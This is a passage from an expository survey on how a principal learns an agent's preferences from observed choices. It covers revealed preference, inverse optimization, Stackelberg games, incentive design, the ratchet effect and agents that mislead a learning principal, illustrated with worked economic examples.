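If L and the constant in front are both 1 and the error is 0.1, this comes to about 530,000 observations for two goods and 53 trillion for ten. These are upper limits, but they suggest that smoothness alone does not help a principal much when there are many goods.

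The same argument makes a passed GARP test informative. Once the sample is large enough, any sufficiently smooth demand pattern that fits the data must be close to the buyer's actual demand, so a buyer far from every utility maximizer will probably fail. In simulations with four goods, Gauthier and colleagues found that GARP needed large samples to detect small departures from utility maximization, while a test of expected utility needed only modest samples. They also acknowledge that L may be hard to determine in practice.

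### A linear buyer

The number of recorded choices needed becomes manageable if the principal can assume more about the form of the utility function. Zadimoghaddam and Roth study linear utility, where each unit of a good is worth a fixed amount. The buyer can buy any amount of each good up to one unit, including fractions. It ranks the goods by value per dollar and buys in that order until the money runs out.

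If the buyer takes more tea than coffee, tea must offer at least as much value per dollar, so the ratio of tea's value to coffee's is at least the ratio of tea's price to coffee's. Suppose tea is worth 3 to the buyer and coffee 2, but the principal doesn't know this.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Budget | Purchase | What follows for value of tea ÷ value of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
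| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 tea | At least 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 coffee | At most 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 tea, ¼ coffee | At least 1.25 |

After three days, the principal knows that the ratio lies between 1.25 and 2. If tea costs 6 and coffee 5, it can predict that the buyer will take tea first, because the price ratio is only 1.2. If tea costs 7 and coffee 5, the price ratio is 1.4 and the principal can't tell. (A budget that covers both goods in full reveals nothing, since the buyer takes everything.)

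The principal can predict the agent's choices without knowing the true ratio of 1.5 exactly, because it can err only when a new price ratio falls in the range its records leave uncertain. We can define one zone just below 1.5 and another just above, each with a 2.5 percent chance of containing a new day's price ratio. If at least one recorded day fell into each zone, the uncertain range lies inside the two zones and the chance of an error is at most 5 percent. The chance that 146 recorded days all missed a given zone is 0.975¹⁴⁶, or about 2.5 percent, so the chance that they all missed one zone or the other is at most 5 percent. So 146 days are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution of prices.

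For n goods, Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method keeps bounds like these for every pair of goods. It divides the permitted error ε among the pairs, so it needs about n²/ε observations, times a logarithmic factor. For 100 goods and an error of 5 percent, that is 200,000 observations before the logarithmic factor.

### Prediction as classification

In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues reduced this to about d/ε for d goods, or 2,000 in the same case. They treated the buyer as a multi-class linear classifier, a rule that sorts each input into one of many categories. The classifier describes each category by a list of D numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and picks the category with the highest total.

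For a linear buyer, the input is the day's prices and budget, and the categories are baskets. The numbers are the quantities in the basket, and the weights are the buyer's values, so D equals d. When the buyer is short of money, we need to consider only baskets that use the whole budget and contain at most one partly bought good, because one of them is always optimal.

On day 3, there were two such baskets. One was a unit of tea with ¼ of coffee, and the other was ⅖ of tea with a unit of coffee. If v and w are the values of tea and coffee, the buyer's choice implies

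v + w/4 ≥ 2v/5 + w,

which simplifies to v ≥ 1.25w, the bound in the table. With more goods, an inequality of this kind can involve several values at once. The learner fits all the values together and no longer has to split its permitted error among pairs.

A learner needs few observations because it can always choose weights that depend on only about D of the m recorded days. The other days played no part in setting the weights, so they serve as a fair test. A rule with an error above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−D). There are at most m^D ways to pick the D days, so the chance that any such rule passes is at most m^D × (1 − ε)^(m−D). This bound becomes tiny once m is larger than D/ε by a logarithmic factor.

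The learner can find suitable weights with a support vector machine, a standard method that finds the smallest weights under which every chosen basket scores at least 1 higher than every alternative. There can be an enormous number of alternatives, but the learner only has to check the second-best basket for each day, which differs from the best one by moving money from one good to another.

No method can predict the agent from many fewer than d/ε recorded choices. Suppose the buyer has a budget of 1 and one reference good always costs 1. There are 100 other goods. On some days, one of them also costs 1 and the other 99 cost 10. The buyer's choice on such a day shows whether that one good is worth more to the buyer than the reference good, but reveals nothing about the other 99. If these days make up a tenth of all days, each of the 100 comparisons comes up about once in 1,000 days, and the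 principal has to wait until most of them have come up.

### Other forms of utility

Balcan and colleagues extend the method to other standard classes of utility function. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Class | Utility of a basket x | Observations for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Σ aⱼxⱼ | d/ε |
| Separable, piecewise linear and concave, with at most κ segments per good of known length | Sum over goods, with each further segment of a good worth less per unit | κd/ε |
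| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES), with known ρ | (Σ aⱼxⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ) | d/ε |
| Leontief | The smallest of the xⱼ/aⱼ | 1 |

The separable class describes a buyer who values the first half-kilo of coffee more than the next. The learner can treat each such segment as a separate good, so d goods with κ segments each act like κd goods.

In the CES class, ρ measures how easily one good replaces another. At ρ = 1 the utility is linear, and as ρ falls, the buyer increasingly wants some of everything. If the principal knows ρ, it can reduce the problem to the linear case by replacing each quantity xⱼ with xⱼ^ρ.

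A Leontief buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, like a baker who uses three parts flour to one part butter, so one purchase reveals the proportions. The principal would learn more slowly if the baker instead told it what random baskets were worth, because each answer gives only an upper limit on every ingredient's share. Balcan and colleagues' method for that case needs about d/ε answers, times a logarithmic factor.

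For the linear, separable and CES classes, the bounds also hold with quantity discounts or goods that come only in whole units, though computing the weights may then take much longer.

### Agents and prices outside the shop

The linear buyer is one case of an agent that weighs the features of its options and picks the best. Recovering the weights from the agent's choices is called inverse optimization, and it is also used in transport, power systems and health care. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) looks for the tightest possible bounds on prediction error for this problem, since the usual learning-theory measures can be hard to calculate and often give bounds that are too loose.

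Prices may not follow any fixed distribution. For example, a competitor might change them in response to what the buyer did yesterday. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization* gives a method for predicting a linear buyer that limits the total number of wrong predictions, even if someone else sets the prices in response to earlier events. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) covers agents whose options change from round to round. If the agent followed the predictions instead of its own judgment, its total loss would grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

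*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves a stronger result for whole-number choices. Under certain conditions, the learner makes only a finite number of mistakes, however long it watches. This could not hold for the tea buyer without some further restriction, because someone could always pick a price ratio inside the remaining gap, where the principal has to guess. But an agent that chooses whole numbers up to some limit faces only finitely many different comparisons, so the gaps can't keep shrinking forever.

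### Buyers who make mistakes

Suppose that on a fourth day tea costs 11 and coffee costs 10, and the tea buyer absent-mindedly takes coffee. The principal would infer that the ratio of tea's value to coffee's is at most 1.1, but it already knows that the ratio is at least 1.25, so no linear utility function fits all four days.

The principal can instead look for the function that fits best. Balcan and colleagues show that if some linear function describes the buyer on all but a share η of days, the principal can bring the prediction error down to η + ε with about d/ε² observations, where d is the number of goods, again ignoring logarithms. For 10 goods and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 observations instead of 200. More data is needed because a single wrong prediction no longer rules out a function, so the principal has to compare error rates. If even the best function is wrong on 10 percent of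 days, the guaranteed bound on the error never falls below 10 percent.

Another approach picks the preference that disagrees least with the recorded choices. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which this estimate converges to the agent's true preference as the record grows, even though the agent sometimes makes mistakes.

If the agent is more likely to choose the better option but doesn't always choose it, the principal can estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) finds that this takes fewer comparisons when only a few features matter. For example, a person choosing a flat may care about rent and commuting time but ignore dozens of other details in the listing.

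An agent can also err in the same direction every time. For example, a dispatcher might consistently pick delivery routes that are both slower and more expensive than necessary. Methods that try to reproduce these routes as best choices end up with compromise weights on time and cost. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, instead looks for weights whose best route beats the dispatcher's on both. If such weights exist for every recorded case, the chance of failing on a new case falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, up to logarithmic factors. This helps a principal that wants better routes, but it doesn't predict what the dispatcher will do.

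### Good predictions from the wrong values

Guarantees that rely on random prices hold only while prices keep coming from the same distribution. Suppose tea has always cost either the same as coffee or more than twice as much. A principal that thinks the buyer values tea 1.9 times as much as coffee will predict every purchase correctly, even if the true ratio is 1.5. If the principal then gets control of prices and charges 1.7 times as much for tea as for coffee, it will expect the buyer to take tea first, but the buyer will take coffee. More observations at the old prices would not have exposed the error.

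A principal can limit in advance how much a rule's error could grow when the distribution of situations changes. If no situation becomes more than k times as likely as before, an error rate of ε can grow to at most kε. Suppose a rule is wrong on 1 percent of days, and all its errors fall on the 2 percent of days with a discount. It is then wrong on half of the discount days. If discounts spread to 20 percent of days, the rule will be wrong on 10 percent of all days. If they apply every day, it will be wrong half the time.

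*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) measures accuracy on a separate distribution that represents how the principal will use what it learned. The number of comparisons needed then depends on how far apart the options are in value and on how well the recorded comparisons connect them. If someone has compared teas only with other teas and coffees only with other coffees, the principal can't tell from the record whether they prefer tea to coffee. With only a few comparisons between the two groups, the answer depends on those few. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the bound on the error is inversely proportional to a measure of this connectedness.

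A principal that can predict a buyer's purchases at all prices may still not know the buyer's whole ranking of baskets. Kübler and colleagues assume that the buyer's preferences are smooth and that the observations eventually cover the whole range of interest. With a large enough record, the principal can then predict demand as precisely as it likes at every price in a bounded range. The record eventually reveals how the buyer ranks any particular pair of baskets, unless the buyer is indifferent between them, but after any fixed number of observations the ranking of some pairs is still unknown. *Preference Identification* (2018) finds that without suitable conditions, even a large finite record may not approximate the true preference when an infinite record would determine it exactly.

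Without smoothness, even complete knowledge of a buyer's demand may not be enough to predict all of the buyer's choices. In 1977, Andreu Mas-Colell constructed two preferences that lead to the same purchases at all prices but rank some pair of baskets in opposite ways. A seller could not distinguish them by observing purchases, but offering the buyer a direct choice between those two baskets would reveal the difference.

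## Choosing the incentives in order to learn

### Halving the range

In the tea example, the principal had to wait for other people to set a useful price. After three days it knew that the buyer valued tea between 1.25 and 2 times as much as coffee. If tea had then cost three times as much as coffee, the buyer's choice would have taught it nothing. If the principal sets the prices itself, it can charge 1.625 times as much for tea as for coffee, halfway between the two limits. Whichever drink the buyer takes first, that choice rules out half of the range.

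Narrowing a range of width 1 to a width of ε takes log₂(1/ε) trials of this kind, rounded up. A principal that only watches learns much more slowly. If price ratios are drawn uniformly at random from the same range, the gap around the true ratio after m days is about 2/m wide on average.

| Width of the remaining range | Trials with chosen prices | Days with random prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 20 |
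| 0.01 | 7 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 2 million |

No method can beat halving when each trial has only two possible answers. After k trials there are at most 2ᵏ different records, and to distinguish 1/ε parts of the range, the principal needs a different record for each part.

The principal in the contract example could use the same search to find the cost of action 2. The search assumes that the agent knows this cost, accepts any offer that exceeds it, and considers only the current offer. One mistaken answer makes the search fail, because the principal discards the half of the range that contains the true cost and never returns to it.

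### Steering the agent to a target

A seller with many goods could run a search like this for every feature of the buyer's valuation, but it may only want to know which prices bring the most profit. In the earlier example from Roth and colleagues, where the buyer valued x units at √x and each unit cost the seller 1, profit peaks at a price of 2, then falls more and more gradually as the price rises. A curve that flattens like this is not concave, and the standard methods for finding a maximum by trial and error need concavity. Without it, profit from many goods can have several peaks, and a seller may settle on a low one.

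Roth and colleagues get around this by working with quantities instead of prices. To sell x units, the seller has to charge 1/(2√x), so its profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave and peaks at x = 1/16.

The seller can't choose the quantity, but it can adjust the price until the buyer takes the quantity it has in mind. If the buyer takes too much of a good, the seller raises that good's price, and if the buyer takes too little, the seller lowers it. For a target quantity x̂,

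new price = old price + η × (quantity bought − x̂),

where η sets the size of the adjustments. Suppose the target is 1/16, η is 4 and the seller starts at a price of 1. The buyer takes 1/4, which is too much, so the price goes up to 1.75. It then rises to 1.83 and 1.88, and keeps approaching 2. Once the buyer takes roughly the target quantity, the seller records its profit, picks another target and repeats the process. A standard method for concave functions tells it which targets to try.

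From the price that leads the buyer to purchase a target quantity, the seller also learns what a little more of the good would be worth to the buyer at that quantity. But the seller never has to combine these figures into a valuation, and it learns nothing about quantities it had no reason to try.

The method assumes that the buyer chooses whatever maximizes its value minus what it pays. The buyer's valuation must be strongly concave, meaning its returns diminish at some minimum rate or faster. A buyer that values every unit of tea at exactly 3 doesn't meet this condition. It buys as much as it can at any price below 3 and nothing at any price above 3, so the seller can't steer it to an amount in between. The valuation also can't change too abruptly with the quantities, and the seller's profit must be concave as a function of the quantities the buyer purchases. Roth and colleagues show that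 the profit condition holds for several standard classes of valuation, including CES, if the seller's costs are convex.

Under these conditions, the number of trials grows polynomially with the number of goods and with 1/ε, where ε is the permitted loss of profit. If the buyer's responses are exact, the number depends on the logarithm of 1/ε instead, as in the search by halving. The slower version still works when the buyer only roughly maximizes, or when its choices include random noise that averages zero.

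Roth and colleagues apply the same idea to a city that wants to reduce total travel time with tolls but doesn't know how much traffic slows each road. Total travel time is a convex function of the traffic on each road, but not of the tolls. The city can therefore adjust the tolls until it gets a target pattern of traffic, and then look for a better pattern. The method assumes that after each change the drivers, who are the agents here, settle into an equilibrium in which nobody could save time or money by switching routes.

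### What a noisy reply reveals

Some principals can't set a price or make a payment, but can still change their own behavior and see how the agent responds, as park rangers can with their patrols and poachers. In this kind of Stackelberg game, the leader announces how often it will take each action, and the follower picks a reply.

A follower that always picks its best reply shows the leader only which reply is best, not by how much. The leader can learn more by changing its own strategy until the follower switches, but each change affects the value of all the follower's replies at once. Some replies may be best only against a small set of the leader's strategies, and the leader has to find that set. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier methods for such followers could need a number of trials exponential in the size of the game.

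Wu and colleagues show that learning is much easier if the follower makes mistakes of a regular kind. In their model, the follower chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × expected utility), like the noisy workers who serviced machines, though here a larger λ means fewer mistakes. The log odds of one action over another are λ times the difference in their expected utilities, so the frequencies of the actions reveal that difference, as they did for the workers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and λ is 7.6, an estimate from experiments with people.

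| Advantage of the better action | How often a perfect follower takes it | How often a noisy follower takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.95% |

In the last row, the noise doesn't help much because the follower takes the worse action about once in 2,000 rounds. The leader therefore needs a long record to measure an advantage that large.

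The leader may also need this information more when its follower is noisy. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| Leader's action | If the follower takes its first action | If the follower takes its second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a perfect follower, the leader should take action 2, which earns it 1.1. With λ = 7.6, the follower takes its first action 32 percent of the time, so on average the leader loses about 31 by taking action 2 and gains about 32 by taking action 1. A leader that had only faced perfect followers could not have predicted this.

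If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact frequencies, m linearly independent strategies are enough to work out everything that affects the follower's replies. If the follower has n actions, there are m(n − 1) unknown differences in utility. Each strategy supplies n − 1 log odds, each a known weighted average of those differences, so m strategies give the leader as many equations as unknowns. Giving the follower more actions does not increase the number of strategies the leader has to try.

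Usually the leader sees only one action at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that the leader then needs about m × log(mn/δ)/(ρε²) observations to get within ε with probability 1 − δ, and that no method can succeed with many fewer. Here ρ depends on how noisy the follower is and is typically around 1/n. With 10 actions on each side, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 76,000 observations, ignoring constants.

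The leader can't learn how much the follower likes or dislikes the leader's action in itself, because this doesn't affect the follower's reply. To learn the size of the differences between the follower's utilities, the leader also has to know λ. If the true λ is 15.2 and the leader assumes 7.6, it will estimate every difference at twice its true size. This error doesn't matter if the leader only wants to predict the same follower's replies, since they depend only on the product of λ and the utilities.

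### One strategy can hide what matters for another

A noisy follower does not help a leader that never changes its own strategy. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Antoine Bergerault, Cyrille Kone and Giorgia Ramponi prove this with a pair of games, retold here as a story about inspections. An inspector visits a firm in the morning half the time and in the afternoon otherwise. The firm can recycle its waste or dump it. One kind of firm would dump in the morning, so it recycles more when morning visits are more likely. Another kind would dump in the afternoon. If q is the chance of a morning visit, the morning dumper values recycling q − ½ more than dumping, and the afternoon dumper values it ½ − q more.

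When visits are split evenly between morning and afternoon, both firms are indifferent and recycle half the time, so the inspector can't tell them apart even after a million visits. Suppose the inspector wants as much recycling as possible and the firm's λ is 4. If all visits are in the morning, the morning dumper recycles 88 percent of the time and the afternoon dumper 12 percent. Any schedule the inspector chooses using only the record from evenly split visits will get at least 38 percentage points less recycling from one of the two firms than the best schedule for that firm would. A few weeks of morning visits would show the inspector which firm it is dealing with.

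Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi assume that the follower makes the same regular mistakes as in Wu and colleagues' model and knows the leader's strategy when it chooses. They also assume that its reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so the leader only has to learn d weights. Even a leader that chooses its strategies as cleverly as possible can't learn them arbitrarily fast. For some games, every method loses at least

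(R/44) × √(d/K)

on average after K interactions, compared with the leader's best strategy, where R is the largest reward the leader can get. (The proof requires at least 32 features and at least four interactions per feature.) In their hard case, the leader has d actions and exactly one of them makes the follower slightly more cooperative. The leader has to spread its K trials over all of them, which leaves about K/d for each, and random error hides any effect much smaller than √(d/K). Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many interactions.

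Their own method reaches this rate in K, with a loss of about d/√K, times logarithmic factors. After each reply, the leader finds the weights that make the replies so far most likely, then picks the strategy whose reply should reduce its uncertainty the most. The most informative strategies make the follower nearly indifferent between options that differ in the features the leader is still unsure about.

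The guarantee holds only after an initial exploration phase, whose length grows exponentially as the follower becomes less noisy. For the simulated park, the formula would require roughly 100,000 exploratory interactions, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The simulations used either 50 or none, and the choice made very little difference, so the formula is probably far too cautious for games like this one.

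The park is a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. It has 23 cells that poachers can reach, and the rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each. Poachers see how often the rangers use each schedule, then choose a cell. They prefer cells with many animals, and full patrol coverage cuts a cell's value to them by two thirds. The rangers know that animals and patrols affect poachers' choices but not how much, and must estimate this from up to 1,600 observed choices.

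Bergerault and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times and compared their method with five others. Two of these chose patrols at random, one just at the start and the other anew each time. The other three learned from an already solved game, in which rangers and poachers were in equilibrium. On the rangers' original goal, choosing patrols in order to learn worked better than choosing them at random and about as well as the best of the three methods that used the solved game. On ten new goals, such as protecting different cells, patrols based on what this method had learned did better than those of every other method, without any further observations.

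The simulated poachers behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment can't show how well it would work on real ones. In another simulated game, only one of the leader's actions affected what the follower wanted. The method found that action quickly, and its advantage over choosing actions at random grew with the number of actions that had no effect on what the follower wanted.

### Paying players to learn a game

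The rangers in this model face poachers who consider only the current patrol. Many agents instead choose based on past experience. Suppose an agent prefers action A to action B by 0.3, and the principal tries to find this figure by varying a payment for B. It pays 0.5 a round for 100 rounds, which makes B better by 0.2 a round, or 20 in total. Then it lowers the payment to 0.2. A is now better by 0.1 a round, but an agent that chooses the action with the higher running total will keep choosing B for another 200 rounds. A principal that expects an immediate response will wrongly conclude that the agent's preference for A is less than 0.2.

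Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) solve this problem in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* for any agents whose average regret tends to zero. As with the advertisers in the ad auctions, regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always taking its best single action. The agents play a game with one another repeatedly, and the principal can add a payment to each of their actions.

With a single agent, the principal acts as its opponent, trying to minimize the agent's utility plus payment while keeping the total of the payments across actions constant. In practice, it lowers the payment for whatever the agent has been choosing and raises the others. Payments that exactly offset the agent's preferences would hold it to the same reward for every action, and a principal with a good learning rule keeps the agent's average reward close to that level over time. If the average payments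 left one action clearly better than the others, the agent could have earned more by sticking with it, and its regret would be large. So the average payments must come close to offsetting the preferences. In the example, the average payment for B ends up about 0.3 higher than for A.

When there are several agents, the principal also sends each one a signal before each round. The signals let the principal study one agent at a time, provided that each agent has low regret for every signal separately.

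The number of rounds is polynomial in M, the number of combinations of actions, and grows like 1/ε². Binary search needed only log(1/ε) trials, but here the principal needs more because the agents can make mistakes. An agent whose total regret over T rounds can be as high as C√T could behave the whole time as if B were worth C/√T more than it is. To rule out an error of ε, the principal needs at least C²/ε² rounds, however it sets the payments. Zhang and colleagues also show that the smallest total payment is proportional to the number of rounds.

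Payments for an agent's own actions can't reveal how much the agent cares about what other agents do. Suppose two neighbors each choose between loud and quiet music. A landlord who pays them for quiet can learn how much each values playing loud music, even if this depends on what the other is playing. But the landlord can't learn how much either suffers from the other's noise, because neither can do anything about it. The landlord can predict how they will behave under any payments, but not whether a ban on loud music would make them better off.

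Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, greatly reduce the number of rounds the principal needs. For n agents with M possible combinations of actions and an error of ε, the number grows like Mn³/ε². With three agents, four actions each and an error of 0.1, this is about 170,000 rounds, ignoring constants, compared with 23 trillion under the formula they give for Zhang and colleagues' method. The principal sees only the actions the agents take. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that each agent keeps a separate memory for each signal, so an agent responds to a new signal as if it had no history, and the principal can search by halving again. This is reasonable for software that stores its data this way, but a person will still remember last month's bonus when the principal changes the signal.

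The method also works for games with several stages, such as poker. The principal then uses what it learns to guide the agents toward the equilibrium it likes best. After T rounds, its shortfall from that equilibrium is about T^(−1/4), and its average payment per round is about T^(−1/8). The average payment approaches zero, but halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

### Agents who don't yet know their own rewards

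An agent may also have to find out what it likes. A patient who has just started a medicine doesn't know how bad the side effects will be. A clinic that pays patients to take their pills sees whether they take them, but not how they feel.

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) begins with an agent that knows its average reward from each action and always picks the action with the highest total of reward and payment. Each choice gives the same kind of inequalities as in the contract example, and the principal can use any set of rewards that satisfies them all. The principal sometimes offers random payments to learn, and otherwise offers the smallest payment that it thinks will produce the action it wants. Its regret over T rounds grows like √(T log T), so its average loss per round after a million rounds is about an eleventh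 of what it is after 5,000.

In a companion paper, *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), the agent is still trying out its actions, and some of its choices are mistakes. Suppose taking the pills costs a patient 3. The patient skips them when the clinic pays 2 and takes them at 3.2, 3.5 and 4, but skips them at 5 after misjudging the side effects. No cost fits all five choices, so Dogan and colleagues look for the rewards that violate the inequalities as little as possible. A cost of 3.3 is off by 0.1 for the choice at 3.2 and by 1.7 for the one at 5, or 1.8 in total. A cost of 5 would fit the mistaken choice but would be off by 4.3 in total for the others.

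The agent can learn by any method that keeps its chance of picking the wrong action within a certain limit. Dogan and colleagues prove that a simple agent meets this condition if it mostly takes the action that has worked best so far and occasionally tries another at random. The principal's average loss still tends to zero, though the agent's experiments add to it as well as the principal's own. They tested the method in simulations of a utility that pays another company to reserve battery capacity for the grid.

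### Learning while steering

A principal that wants to improve its agents' behavior as it learns has to decide how often to experiment. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, study a planner that taxes or subsidizes a group of agents to bring them to a target, such as a set level of electricity use for each household. They assume that the agents reach the equilibrium of the game created by each new set of taxes or subsidies, and that the agents' private costs are convex in a way that makes this equilibrium unique. The planner knows the general form of these costs but not their coefficients.

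Suppose that using one more unit of electricity changes a household's private cost by −6 + 2x, where x is the amount it already uses, and that the planner doesn't know the coefficients −6 and 2. Without a tax, the household uses 3 units. With a tax of p per unit, it stops where −6 + 2x + p = 0, so each response gives the planner an equation in the two coefficients. The household uses 2.5 units under a tax of 1 and 1.5 units under a tax of 3, and the planner can work out both coefficients from these two responses. To get the household to use 2 units, the planner should then set a tax of 2. The planner would learn little from a tax of 6 or more, since the household would use nothing at any of these rates. The estimator therefore leaves out responses at the limits of what the agent can do.

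Real measurements are noisy, so the planner has to fit the coefficients to many responses. If it always set nearly the same tax, it would see nearly the same use every time and couldn't separate the household's reaction from the noise. But constant experimenting would never hold the household at the target. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore have the planner alternate between test taxes and the tax that looks best so far, testing less often over time. The error in the coefficients then shrinks like 1/√t over t rounds. The total squared loss, compared with that of a planner that knew the costs all along, grows like √t × log t, so the average per round tends to zero.

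Estimation is harder when the noise is in the household's costs, for example because of the weather, than when it is in the meter. Noise in the costs changes how much the household uses, so ordinary fitting gives biased coefficients no matter how many rounds the planner observes. The planner can correct this by repeating the same tax several times and combining the responses, which preserves both rates if the agents have a wide enough range of actions.

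The number of coefficients can itself be a problem. With 10 households, if each household's cost of using one more unit is a cubic polynomial in all 10 households' use, the planner has to learn 286 coefficients for each household.

The household in this model responds only to the current tax. A household that understood the method could cut its use to 2 units at a tax of 1, and the planner might then think that tax was enough. Dogan and colleagues note that in their setting, too, an agent that knows how the principal learns can earn more by acting as if its rewards were different.

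## Agents who hide their type, and ways to make truth pay

In 1931, the industrial sociologist Stanley Mathewson described factory workers who deliberately produced less than they could. In one department of a tire plant that paid by output, workers had pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that $7 was the most anyone could earn there, and limited their output to match.

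When a principal deals more than once with an agent whose type it doesn't know, and can't bind itself to future terms, the agent may give up something today to pass for another type. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good results raise what the principal demands and the demand doesn't come down again. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modeled it in 1985, and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole developed the theory from 1988 on.

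### Why an able worker produces less

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, give a simple numerical version. A worker keeps the full value of what they produce but pays the firm a fixed fee, like someone renting a food stand. Producing y units costs an able worker 0.005y² in effort and a less able one 0.01y². Each worker can produce 50 or 100 units.

| Worker | Output | Cost of effort | Left before the fee |
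|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Able | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Less able | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Less able | 50 | 25 | 25 |

An able worker who produces 50 units instead of 100 therefore gives up 12.5. An able worker would pay the firm a fee of up to 50 and a less able one up to 25, but in this version the firm can charge only 33 or 15. One worker in three is able, and only able workers would pay 33, so a firm that doesn't know the worker's type can expect 11 from the higher fee. It prefers the 15 that everyone will pay. A firm that knows the worker is able charges 33.

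The two deal with each other in two stages. The fee is 15 in the first stage, and the second stage lasts twice as long, so its fee is 30 or 66. An able worker who produces 100 in the first stage earns 35, then pays the fee of 66 and earns 34, for a total of 69. One who produces 50 earns 22.5 in the first stage, which is 12.5 less, but then pays a fee of 30, which is 36 less, and earns 70, for a total of 92.5.

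If every able worker produces 50, firms learn nothing from an output of 50. The able workers can't all reveal themselves either, because firms would then take an output of 50 as proof of low ability, and each able worker would gain by producing 50.

### Concealment in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues ran this game with 159 people in France, mostly engineering and business students. The participants played firms and able workers, and a computer played the less able workers. Participants played five single-stage rounds, in which an able worker has no reason to hide, and then 20 two-stage rounds, with new partners each round.

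Able workers chose the low output about 4 percent of the time in single-stage rounds and 61 percent of the time when a second stage followed. Firms charged the high fee after 92 percent of high outputs and 12 percent of low ones. At those rates, an able worker could expect to earn about 88 by hiding and 72 by not hiding. Four of the 14 able workers never hid, while nine hid in nearly every round once they had some practice.

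Earlier experiments had found less concealment. In a two-period game that Chaudhuri ran in 1998, most agents revealed their type even when it was against their interest, and the principals often failed to use the information. In 1999, David Cooper and colleagues had students and Chinese factory managers play a game between planners and firms for high stakes. The researchers found a ratchet effect, but the players took time to learn how revealing their type would hurt them. Charness and colleagues think their results were stronger because their game was easier to understand, though they say they can't prove it. If they are right, a principal can learn more from agents who are new to the job than from agents who have seen what happens to high performers.

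### Misleading a principal that learns

Most learning methods described so far assume that the agent considers only the current offer. An agent that looks further ahead can mislead them by consistently imitating another type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, retold here with a client and a freelancer. The client announces how often its jobs will pay the low fee, and the freelancer accepts or declines each job before finding out which fee it pays. Other work is worth 0.2 to the freelancer, but the client doesn't know this.

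| Fee | If the freelancer accepts | If the freelancer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Client gets 1, freelancer gets 0 | Client gets 0, freelancer gets 0.2 |
| High | Client gets 0, freelancer gets 1 | Client gets 0, freelancer gets 0.2 |

An honest freelancer accepts as long as the client pays the high fee at least 20 percent of the time. A client that learns this will pay the low fee 80 percent of the time, which gives the client 0.8 on average and the freelancer 0.2. But if the freelancer behaves as if other work were worth 0.9, the client concludes that it has to pay the high fee 90 percent of the time. The client then gets 0.1 on average and the freelancer gets 0.9.

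The lie costs the freelancer very little. If the client searches by halving, it first offers the low fee on 50 percent of jobs. The honest freelancer accepts and the lying one declines. Over the first three trials, the honest freelancer earns 0.95 and the lying one 0.6. On the fourth, the lying freelancer accepts an offer worth 0.94 to it and is already ahead of the honest one.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower (here the freelancer) can bring about any outcome that gives the leader (the client) at least as much as the leader could guarantee itself if the follower replied in the worst possible way. In this example the client can't guarantee itself anything, because the freelancer can always decline. The follower can also compute its best lie quickly, but it must know the leader's payoffs and keep behaving like the type it is imitating.

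A more sophisticated client would expect the freelancer to lie. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated game that one player knows and the other has only an imperfect clue about. Both players choose a strategy for the whole repeated game, and the paper looks for pairs of strategies where neither would gain by switching. Each player's benchmark is what it could earn as a leader that knew the game and faced a follower that simply gave its best reply.

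There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player reaches its benchmark. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a set of games for which no equilibrium gives the other player its benchmark on average, however long they play. The less informed player may work out what the game is and still be unable to profit fully, because if it used the information that way, the informed player would have switched to a strategy that revealed less. This shows only that a principal can fail to catch up. When neither player fully knows the game, the one with the poorer clue sometimes does better, because it may learn the rest sooner.

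### How much there is to gain from deception

An agent can also deceive a principal by setting up a pattern and then breaking it. Suppose a principal bets on whether an agent will show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the bet is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. The principal can instead take a tiny sure payment, and then the agent gets nothing. Each round, the principal picks the option that would have done best against the agent's past choices.

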